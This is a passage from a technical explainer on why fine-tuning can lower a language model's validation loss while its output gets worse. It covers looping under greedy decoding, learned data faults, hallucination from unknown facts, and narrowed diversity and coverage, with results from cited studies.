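| | Lowest-loss model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going back | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Probability of each branch | 0.14 | 0.168 |
| Loss at the junction | 1.74 nats | 1.80 nats |
| Result of greedy decoding | Goes back forever | Takes a branch, right about one time in five |

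Here, training that lowered the loss from 1.80 to 1.74 would make a model that had occasionally succeeded loop endlessly. Similarly, in the researchers' experiment, an 85-million-parameter Transformer trained on such walks reached the goal only 5.5% of the time with greedy decoding, although guessing a branch would have succeeded 20% of the time. The opposite can happen in hyperfitting, where training on a tiny dataset raises validation loss but makes greedy text less repetitive.

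Once a loop has begun, the model's own text can keep it going. When 0.1% of the training walks did nothing but return to the start over and over, the model behaved almost normally at first. After it had returned several times, the probability of returning again rose towards 1. As in the earlier example of a model that writes junk half the time, the model infers from the text so far what kind of text should follow.

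Some loops can form without this feedback. In another version of the puzzle, all five branches were equally likely in training. The model had slight preferences among them that persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same few. The model's second choice also tended to stay the same, even though greedy decoding never took it, so the persistence didn't come only from the model reading its own earlier choices. Accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% with sampling.

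Sampling doesn't make up for what the model failed to learn. In a version of the first puzzle whose training walks also explored wrong branches, sampling broke most of the loops, but the model's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

### Recovering from bad text

If models usually recover from their slips, the damage stays close to what the middle column of the first table shows. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that a Transformer trained on Wikipedia did usually recover. They had it continue four kinds of text: real articles, its own writing, real articles with the words shuffled, and random words. It wrote fairly good sentences even after shuffled text, and its continuations of random words had some basic sentence structure.

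They then compared the model's short continuations of real text with its short continuations of its own text. The two were within 0.3% of each other on BLEU, which measures overlap with real text, and the gap didn't grow as the preceding text went from 20 to 60 tokens. On another measure, which reflects variety, the continuations of real text scored at most 0.8% higher. Shuffling the preceding text lowered BLEU by 5.9% at 20 tokens and 10.2% at 60, so BLEU could detect damage from poor preceding text.

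This is good evidence against the idea that every small error keeps growing. But the model was small, the passages were short, and the text was the same kind it had trained on. BLEU would also not detect a wrong dose in an otherwise normal sentence, and an average can hide a few answers that never recover.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also argues against treating errors as independent and permanent. When a model answers the same question several times, its most common answer is often more accurate than a single one. If errors compounded uniformly, the repeated attempts would produce several failures instead.

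Models also differ in how well they recover from earlier errors. Pipis and colleagues took one of OpenThinker's responses just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it, again by greedy decoding. The teacher didn't loop and made substantial progress on the problem, so the response was still recoverable at that point, even though OpenThinker couldn't continue it well.

When a model's loss is low after flawed text, the model may have become good at predicting the flaws rather than recovered from them. *When Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026) found this in models that generate music. Inserting noise into a piece raised the loss briefly, but the loss then fell as the model adapted to the noise by relying on the corrupted passage and making less use of the music before it.

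### Measurements in recent models

Measuring exposure bias directly requires knowing what should come after the model's own text. In distillation, the teacher can provide this, because it can give next-token probabilities after anything the student writes. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured exposure bias this way in a student model that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. It summed the KL divergence between teacher and student over the tokens of the reference answers, then did the same for the student's own answers. The gap between the two totals widened as the answers got longer.

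That alone doesn't show that errors compound. If the student did slightly worse after its own text by the same amount at every token, the gap between the totals would still widen. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure that corrects for this, based on work by Kushal Arora and colleagues:

excess error = (R − B) / B.

R is the total divergence over text the student generates, and B is the total expected over the same length without exposure bias. If R is 12 nats and B is 10 nats, the excess is 20%. This percentage would rise with length if errors compounded, and stay flat if each token added a constant penalty.

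*MemDLM* (2026) made a similar comparison on validation answers with a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It measured the ratio of the loss after the model had filled in part of an answer itself to the loss when that part came from the true answer. This ratio rose steeply during generation with standard training, and much less steeply with a modified training method.

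These results show that the mismatch still exists in recent models. They compare positions within an answer rather than checkpoints within a fine-tuning run, so they don't show whether the mismatch grows as validation loss falls. Fine-tuning on human answers is also harder to study this way, because there is no teacher to provide a doctor's continuation of an answer that already contains errors.

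## Learning the faults of the training text

A model can also write badly because it has learned the faults of its training text. Suppose the clinic had its example answers machine-translated, or copied them from a website that cut every answer off after 300 characters. The validation set is a tenth of the same data, so its answers are stilted or cut off too. Learning the fault helps the model predict those answers, so validation loss falls while the model's answers to patients get worse.

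The falling loss is accurate here, because the model is getting closer to the data. The model in the medical blog post may have learned to write endless lists from its training text, if the developer was right to blame the encyclopedia entries.

Validation loss can reveal a fault learned from the training text only if the validation text is cleaner. A validation set split off from the fine-tuning data has the same faults as the rest. In machine translation, the validation text is often cleaner. Yoo and Kang (2022), in *Lack of Fluency is Hurting Your Translation Model*, point out that most training sentences come from automatic crawling and matching, while people prepare the test sentences with fluency in mind. When Yoo and Kang removed the unnatural parts of the training sentences, translation from German and Russian into English improved.

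### Why the model has to make room for bad text

Suppose 5% of the clinic's answers end with a stray cookie notice from the website, and nothing in the question shows which ones. If the model adds the notice with probability q, its average loss per answer on this choice is

loss = −0.05 · ln q − 0.95 · ln(1 − q).

| Share of the model's answers with the notice | Loss per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.691 |
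| 0.1% | 0.346 |
| 1% | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.215 |

The loss is lowest when the model writes the notice exactly as often as it appears in the data. A model that starts by writing it in 0.1% of answers lowers its average loss by writing it fifty times as often. Its loss rises by 0.05 nats on each clean answer but falls by 3.9 nats on each answer with the notice. A model that never wrote the notice would have an infinite loss.

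Greedy decoding would leave out a notice with a probability of 5%, but it doesn't help if most of the examples have the fault, or if the model can't represent good and bad text separately. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) illustrates the second problem with numbers in place of texts. Most of the data lies around 0, with a smaller group of bad values much higher, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The curve with the lowest log-loss peaks at about 3, between the groups, so even the model's most probable output is unlike the real data.

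They also looked for bad examples in Gigaword, a large set of news articles used to train headline-writing models. Of the 300 headlines they read, 35% contained a fact missing from the text the model would see. One headline said Microsoft would release its software on Thursday, but the text gave no day. A model that assigns high probability to "Thursday" here will also invent days for other articles.

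These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% required some invention. Much of what the model still had to learn was therefore how to make things up.

### Skipping the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, loss truncation, uses this difference in loss. The model first trains on all the examples, because the losses mean little at the start and it can learn fluent English even from a headline with an invented fact. After that, the program compares each new example's loss with those of the last 10,000 examples and skips the example if its loss is in the top fraction c. For the headlines, c was 0.6, so later training skipped the 60% with the highest losses.

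The method comes with a guarantee. It limits the total variation distance between the model's texts and the real ones, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

distance² ≤ ½ · KL(kept data ‖ model) + 2c + c².

When c is 0.6, the last two terms alone add up to 1.56. The distance can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing at that setting, and the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

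In those experiments, people rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Headlines sampled from the ordinary model scored 2.96, and the best ordinary decoding method raised this to 3.51. The truncated model scored 3.79, higher than the human headlines at 3.63. Many of the human headlines contained facts from outside the article, which helps explain their lower score. The truncated model also used an extra step that kept only its most probable outputs, which raised its score. Without that step, it still beat ordinary sampling on a human quality score, 0.70 to 0.58, but its headlines were somewhat less varied.

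The comparison used human ratings, not validation loss. Loss on the full set of headlines would probably have been worse after truncation, because the model assigned less probability to the invented facts. An automatic score based on overlap with the human headlines rose only from 22.8 to 23.2. Kang and Hashimoto expected this, since such a score also rises when a model copies the faults in its references.

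Loss truncation suits faults that are scattered and hard to predict. It can also remove a correct answer that has a high loss because its subject is unusual, such as a rare disease. A fault that runs through every example soon has a low loss, so truncation would leave it in.

### Norwegian learned from machine translation

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) studied one such pervasive fault. Norwegian has few instruction examples written by native speakers, so developers often machine-translate English ones. The translations are mostly correct but contain phrasing a native speaker wouldn't use.

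The researchers started from NorMistral 11B, a model with extensive pretraining on Norwegian, and taught it the chat format with 1,000 English conversations. They then trained it further in two ways, using the same set of about 10,000 prompts:

- **Translated SFT.** The model trained on human-written English answers that Tower-Plus, a 72-billion-parameter translation model, had put into Norwegian.
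- **On-policy RL.** The model wrote eight answers of its own to each Norwegian prompt. Another model, Mistral Nemo 12B, graded them to provide the reward, with the English answer as a guide. The model never trained on a translated answer.

Five native speakers each spent 15 to 20 hours comparing answers to 100 prompts, judging only fluency. They preferred the RL model to the SFT model in 67.5% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, and the researchers attributed most of the remaining difference to occasional traces of translation in the SFT answers.

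To track fluency during training, the researchers built an automatic scorer. They trained it to score corrected sentences above language learners' originals, and genuine Norwegian sentences above versions translated into English and back. Where the native speakers had a preference, the scorer matched it 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a single native speaker judged against the group.

Before either kind of training, the model scored 87.5% for fluency. It sometimes answered in English, which lowered the score. In a longer RL run with a larger judge, fluency rose to about 93% within 50 steps and stayed there. Under translated SFT, fluency fell, and the model used in the human comparison scored 85.7%. The fall probably understates the damage to the model's Norwegian, because the starting score would have been higher without the English answers.

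Sample answers about the Eurovision Song Contest show how small the faults were. After one epoch of SFT, an answer opened with the Norwegian for "Based on its origin", which sounds odd to a native speaker. After three epochs the answer read naturally, but after four it used the wrong preposition before "a night in May", apparently carried over from English.

For the RL run, Samuel and colleagues logged the reward, the KL divergence from the starting model, the length of the answers and how spread out the predictions were. For SFT, they measured fluency and writing ability after each epoch, but not validation loss. Loss on held-out translated answers probably fell at first, as the model learned their wording, but the study doesn't establish that it fell while fluency was declining.

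The two methods also differ in more than the text. RL included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and no native Norwegian answers were available to show what SFT on good text would do. The best evidence that the text itself matters comes from repeating the SFT with other translators. Fluency was 85.7% with Tower-Plus, 82.4% with the next best translator and 68.2% with the smallest, which has 0.1 billion parameters. Translating just the 1,000 conversations used to teach the chat format lowered fluency after RL from 94.2% to 91.0%.

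The judge's own fluency in Norwegian made almost no difference to the trained model's, with a correlation of 0.07 across eight judges. One judge scored 39.0% for fluency, but the model it graded reached 93.1%. The judge only had to understand the answers, while the wording came from the model's pretraining.

Fine-tuning in a smaller language doesn't always reduce fluency. In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that every family of models kept or improved its control of formal and informal tone. Before fine-tuning, the Alibaba model switched language 16.4 times per 100 sentences in its Greek answers, and OpenAI's model did so 9.7 times. After fine-tuning, neither switched at all. OpenAI's model seemed to get worse on one judged test until the researchers found that their own software had put a stray marker in front of correct answers. When they fixed the bug, the model's result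 on that test changed from a loss to a gain.

### Facts the model doesn't know

A fluent, correct answer can still be a poor training target for a particular model. For example, if a doctor's answer names a drug that was absent from the model's earlier training data, fine-tuning still rewards the model for naming it. Several researchers suggested in 2023 that this teaches models to make things up.

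*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model now several generations old. The researchers used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. If every answer was wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. They sorted known facts by whether greedy decoding got them right always, sometimes or never.

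They then fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of each kind and tested it on questions about other facts:

| Training facts | Accuracy at the best checkpoint | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Right only when sampling | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The model trained on unknown facts also got worse at questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these fell from 95.6% at the best checkpoint to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

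The harm came from fitting the unknown facts, not just from having them in the data. The model learned them much more slowly than known ones. At the best checkpoint, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, it had fitted few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. Across all the training mixes, the results roughly followed a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of known facts fitted) − 8.3 · (share of unknown facts fitted),

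where both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If the number of known facts fitted stays the same, fitting unknown facts that make up another 10% of the training set lowers accuracy by 0.83 points. The formula had an R² of 0.86.

Gekhman and colleagues tracked accuracy on held-out questions, not validation loss. By the 50th epoch, the model answered every training question correctly, so validation loss may well have been rising. The late decline in held-out accuracy is therefore closer to overfitting than to a case where quality falls while validation loss keeps falling. In long answers like the clinic's, though, validation loss is averaged over many tokens, so it could keep falling even as accuracy declines.

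The researchers think the model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question absent from the training data, so training on the locations of places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. In another test, the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered was then 61.8% both at the best checkpoint and after 50 epochs, so training on the unknown questions for longer no longer reduced it.

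### Answers that leak between questions

A different explanation is that each update spills over into similar questions. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland developed this account in a 2025 paper, which forms part of Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025). After one update on question x with answer y, the predictions for another question x′ change by approximately

Δ ln π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

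Here η is the learning rate, G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer, K measures how similarly the network treats the two questions, and A makes the probabilities for x′ add up to 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to the first token of an answer, which avoids the complications of longer sequences.

If the clinic's data names a drug for gout, training on that example can also make the drug more likely in an answer about kidney stones. Ren offers this as an explanation of why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts from another. The formula also suggests why this would happen more with unfamiliar facts. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the gap for that token is 0.1, but at a probability of 0.001 the gap is 0.999 and the update is about ten times as strong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced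 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, in which newly learned answers became much more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect", which has a different cause. It arises in preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and lowers the probability of the rejected ones. When a rejected answer is already unlikely, lowering its probability further can concentrate probability on the output that was already most likely. Ordinary SFT has no rejected answers, so the squeezing effect doesn't explain its faults.

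### Guessing or interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on open Qwen and Llama models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it knew before fine-tuning reached 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

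To separate guessing from interference, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on either set rewards the model for answering questions about unknown places, so a habit of guessing should do similar harm in both cases. With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones. With random labels, it fell by at most 4 points at any scale.

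The harm was also greater when the subjects of the new facts looked more like names. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random labels, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of partly garbled name, and 10.3 for fully name-like subjects. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a formula of the same form as Ren and Sutherland's. It calculates the effect on an old fact by multiplying the strength of the push by the overlap between the old fact's subject and the new one's.

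This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. A random label looks so unlike a place name that the model could learn to guess only for such labels. The study also counts only errors on questions the model used to get right, so it measures forgetting and can't show whether the model invents more about things it never knew.

*PRISM* (2026) cites another explanation, from a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues. Training a model on facts it has stored poorly can make it rely less on the specific subject in a question. The model then gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has the right one stored. All these processes could occur in the same fine-tuning run.

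### Confident style and weak facts

Style is easier to learn than facts because the same style appears in every example. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations, for one epoch. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers compared the models' style with ChatGPT's, using a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit:

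| Measure | LLaMA before | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Meanwhile, accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model wrote a tidy overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

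Gudibande and colleagues report human ratings and test scores, not validation loss, but a model could lower its loss on held-out ChatGPT answers considerably just by learning their style. Imitating ChatGPT could still transfer knowledge when the training data was narrow enough. After training on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the larger model scored 27% on Natural Questions, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

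Similar problems appeared in 2026 tests of newer models. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A language model acting as judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 50.5% of the time at the best epoch, up from 38.8% before training. But by the end of training, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out facts had fallen to 79.5%, from 82.0% before fine-tuning and a peak of 86.9% across their runs.

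In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked the individual claims in 3,468 crowd-written conversations. They asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, several questions about each claim to test whether it could recall the claim consistently. It couldn't for about a fifth of the factual claims, so ordinary instruction data contains a good deal that a small model can't reliably recall.

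They then varied the share of known claims in the training answers, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, and a program checked each claim against Wikipedia:

| Known claims in training | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |

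Raising the share of known claims from none to half made almost no difference. This doesn't fit the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found, though the tasks and measures differ. The improvement came only when every claim was known, and the model then refused to write about 214 of the 500 people. The percentages exclude refusals, so part of the gain may come from avoiding the people the model knew least about. Becker and colleagues describe a similar result in their main experiment as the model becoming more cautious about when to answer, not writing better at the same coverage.

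Using more data didn't help. Standard SFT on the much larger Tülu 3 collection produced biographies with 34.4% of claims supported, compared with 36.0% for the small set. Training on the base model's own answers gave 34.0%, because those answers already contained invented facts. Having the model write longer answers and then removing the claims that Wikipedia didn't support raised the figure to 42.3%. In the Norwegian study, training on the model's own text preserved fluency because the model already wrote fluent Norwegian, but that text can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

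## Narrower and overconfident output

Even if every example answer is accurate and well written, fine-tuning can leave a model with fewer ways to answer. If asked the same question ten times, the clinic's model might give ten different replies before fine-tuning and nearly the same reply each time afterwards. If that reply is wrong, asking again won't help.

### One reference answer per prompt

In theory, training on log-loss should preserve variety, because the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. If 30% of the doctors in the data give a particular answer, the model should give that answer 30% of the time.

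Most fine-tuning datasets contain only one answer to each prompt. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out how training on one such example changes a model's token probabilities. A model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. Each update raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is correct, an update with a learning rate of 1 changes their scores by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The probabilities become 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09.

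Training on the sentence "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely after "I like". In pretraining, many other sentences raise the probability of "tea" again. A small fine-tuning set may contain no such sentences, and then training keeps lowering the probability of "tea" as long as it is above zero.

Validation loss reflects some of this narrowing, because it rises if the model becomes more certain than the held-out answers justify. But a pretrained model can usually write in many more styles than the clinic's doctors use, and losing the extra styles lowers the loss. The loss can also fall while the model gets worse at predicting a small group of answers, as long as it improves enough on a larger group.

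### Entropy and temperature

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

H = −Σ p · ln p,

summed over the possible tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, if four tokens are equally likely.

Most programs sample at a chosen temperature T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens. In this invented example, the model chooses among four ways to open an answer:

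| Opening | Before fine-tuning | Before, at T = 0.7 | After fine-tuning | After, at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.942 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

At a temperature of 0.7, fine-tuning raises the chance that ten answers all begin with opening A from 0.04% to 55%, so a setting that used to give varied answers now gives almost identical ones.

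Raising the temperature to 2 would bring opening A back down to 60% if these four were the only options. But if the other 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary evenly split a total probability of 0.1%, a temperature of 2 increases that total to 82%, and the model writes gibberish unless the program discards unlikely tokens first. Li and colleagues make the same objection to using temperature as a remedy.

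They also measured entropy in Llama 3.1 8B after three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts with answers from other models. Entropy was 0.42 after ordinary fine-tuning. Weight decay and random noise in the inputs, two common precautions against overfitting, barely changed it (0.41 and 0.43). With their own loss, GEM, it was 0.76.

### The coverage profile

Some systems use a model's variety directly. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best one, which works only if a good answer turns up among them. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues measure how often a model gives the data's answers too little probability for this to happen:

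Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the data, π is the data's distribution and π̂ is the model's. Despite the name, a lower Cov_N is better, because it counts the answers the model fails to cover.

Suppose the data always gives the same answer to a question. With N = 16, that answer counts as uncovered if the model gives it a probability of 1/16 or less. An answer with a probability of 1/16 still appears at least once in 16 samples 64% of the time, but one with a probability of 1/1,600 appears only 1% of the time. The paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

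KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π̂) over the same answers, while Cov_N is the share of answers for which this quantity is at least ln N. A low average limits that share:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e), for N greater than e.

The limit is loose for long answers because the KL divergence is summed over the whole answer. A gap of 0.004 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 500 tokens, and with N at 100, the limit is then 55% of answers uncovered. Below that limit, the average can fall while the share of uncovered answers grows.

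### Lower loss with worse coverage

The paper demonstrates this with path-finding puzzles. A small Transformer reads a list of connections between numbered nodes, which are arranged in ten layers, and must write a path from start to finish. In two of the layers, the path can go through either of two nodes, so each puzzle has four valid paths, but only one counts as correct.

In 90% of the fine-tuning puzzles, the right path takes the even-numbered node in even layers and the odd-numbered node in odd layers. In the other 10%, it does the reverse. The prompt in principle reveals which rule applies, but the model could not work it out. Before fine-tuning, the model had trained on an equal mix of three kinds of puzzle: one for each rule, and one where the answer was a random valid path.

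During 50,000 updates of fine-tuning, KL divergence fell steadily. Coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both rules about equally well, and then got worse as the model favoured the common rule at the expense of the rare one. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct, better than KL divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one for repeated sampling.

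A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model knows both candidate paths but can't tell which rule applies, so it has to use the same two probabilities for every puzzle:

| | Even split | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common rule's path | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the rare rule's path | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_5 | 0% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
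| Pass@5 | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Pass@16 | almost 100% | 98.1% |

The loss halves and single answers are much better, but five samples are less likely to include the right path. This decline occurs only on the rare puzzles, where pass@5 drops from 97% to 41%.

This is the cleanest controlled case of loss falling while output gets worse on the trained task. Every batch contained new puzzles, so memorisation can't explain the worse output. Each puzzle has exactly one right answer, so the KL divergence equals the expected loss on new puzzles, summed over the path.

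Still, the researchers built the task to create this conflict. Something similar could happen at the clinic if its adult and children's departments recommended different doses and the questions didn't mention age. The model would lower its loss by giving the adult dose most of the time. But nobody can measure the coverage profile directly on real text, because that requires knowing the data's true probabilities. The calculation also shows that someone who asks for one answer could see an improvement while someone who samples many sees a decline.

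The paper's main theorems, however, show that training with log-loss tends to produce good coverage, and can do so with less data than it needs to reach a low KL divergence. For example, a model might give zero probability to a rare answer that never appears in the training set. The model's KL divergence is then infinite, but its coverage worsens only by the answer's small true probability. The experiment therefore shows that coverage can decline as loss falls, not that it usually does.

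### More training, fewer problems solved

An earlier experiment found a large decline in pass@N with a real language model. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 problems from MATH. They trained it to give the answer directly, with no written reasoning, and tested it on 500 other problems:

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
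|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single answers got better in every epoch, but the chance that at least one of 256 answers was correct (pass@256) fell by about a third. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

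On any one problem, a higher chance of being right on the first try also means a higher chance of being right within N tries. When results are averaged over several problems, however, one rate can rise while the other falls. The researchers give an example with two problems. One model is certain of the right answer to the first and of a wrong answer to the second, so it solves half of them however many times it tries. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both, so on average it solves 10% on the first try, 81% within 16 tries, and close to 100% with enough tries.

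The fine-tuned Llama model became overconfident. It assigned more probability to its own greedy answer as training went on, yet only a small fraction of its most confident answers were correct. Easy training problems contributed to this. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest level of problems already lowered pass@256.

The paper doesn't report validation loss for these runs, and it may well have been rising. In the two-problem example, the overconfident model has infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to one right answer, while the cautious model's loss is 2.3 nats per problem. The cautious model would therefore have had the better held-out loss. The paper equates minimising cross-entropy with maximising pass@1, but the two are only roughly equivalent, because the logarithm in cross-entropy makes the penalty for a near-zero probability on the right answer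 far larger than it is under pass@1.

Guessing also raises pass@N when N is very large. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, pass@4,000 fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time. Part of the decline therefore reflects less guessing rather than less mathematical ability.

The problem was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. Current models usually reason before they answer mathematics problems, so this is probably the more relevant result.

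### How much variety fine-tuning removes

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on the Alpaca instructions. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between a model's answers to the same prompt, so a lower score means more variety. A language model rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency.

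Ordinary fine-tuning made all six models' answers to short creative prompts less varied. Mistral 12B's Self-BLEU, which measures overlap among a model's answers, rose from 12.7 to 44.5. Story continuations also became less varied in five of the models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which kept producing step-by-step reasoning because of its earlier post-training.

Judged quality rose in all of these comparisons. The score for Mistral's stories rose from 3.9 to 4.8 even as the stories became more alike. The study doesn't report validation loss and compares models only before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show how variety and loss changed during fine-tuning.

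Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to the model forgetting alternatives it knew from pretraining and neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. They compared several losses meant to counter these effects. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the short prompts. Here p is the probability of the correct token, and p_β is that probability after sharpening the predictions at a temperature β below 1.

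| Loss | Formula per token | Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | – | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Cross-entropy | −ln p | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | −(1 − p)ᵞ · ln p | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | −β · ln p_β | 25.9 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | −g(p) · β · ln p_β | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | −w(p) · ln p | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. With γ = 2, it multiplies the loss by 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and by 0.81 for one with a probability of 0.1. Rarer patterns therefore have more influence on training.

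GEM, the loss from Li and colleagues, mainly lowers the probability of the correct token's strongest competitors and has little effect on unlikely tokens. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to training a sharpened version of the model's predictions to match the data, so the unsharpened predictions can stay flatter. Their method, TOFU, combines GEM with a weight g(p) derived from focal loss. In λ-PR, the weight w(p) is zero for tokens the model already predicts confidently and small for very unlikely ones. λ-PR produced the most varied answers by far, but their quality was lower than before fine-tuning.

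An engineer who chose by validation loss would tend to pick a narrower model over one trained with GEM. If two answers appear in the data in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, GEM with β at 0.7 aims for 0.82 and 0.18. The ordinary loss is then 0.348 nats, compared with 0.325 for a model that matches the data exactly.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, GEM's extra variety raised pass@100 on HumanEval from 75.5% to 82.5%, while the success rate of single attempts stayed about the same (32.7% with cross-entropy and 32.6% with GEM). GEM also reduced forgetting. Scores on six general tests fell by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 with cross-entropy. Adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy worked badly. The bonus acts most strongly on tokens with almost no probability, and the resulting model inserted fragments of code and foreign words into its sentences.

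On mathematics, TOFU had the highest coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) in all nine combinations of model and test, but the average success rate of its individual answers was below cross-entropy's in eight of them. For Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on GSM8K, TOFU's coverage was 88.0%, compared with 81.7% for cross-entropy, but its average success rate was 46.8%, compared with 60.1%. That gap is larger than Klypa and Cherednichenko suggest when they describe these rates as stagnant or slightly lower.

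Chen, Raventós and colleagues instead designed a loss for a known number of attempts:

loss = −ln(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ),

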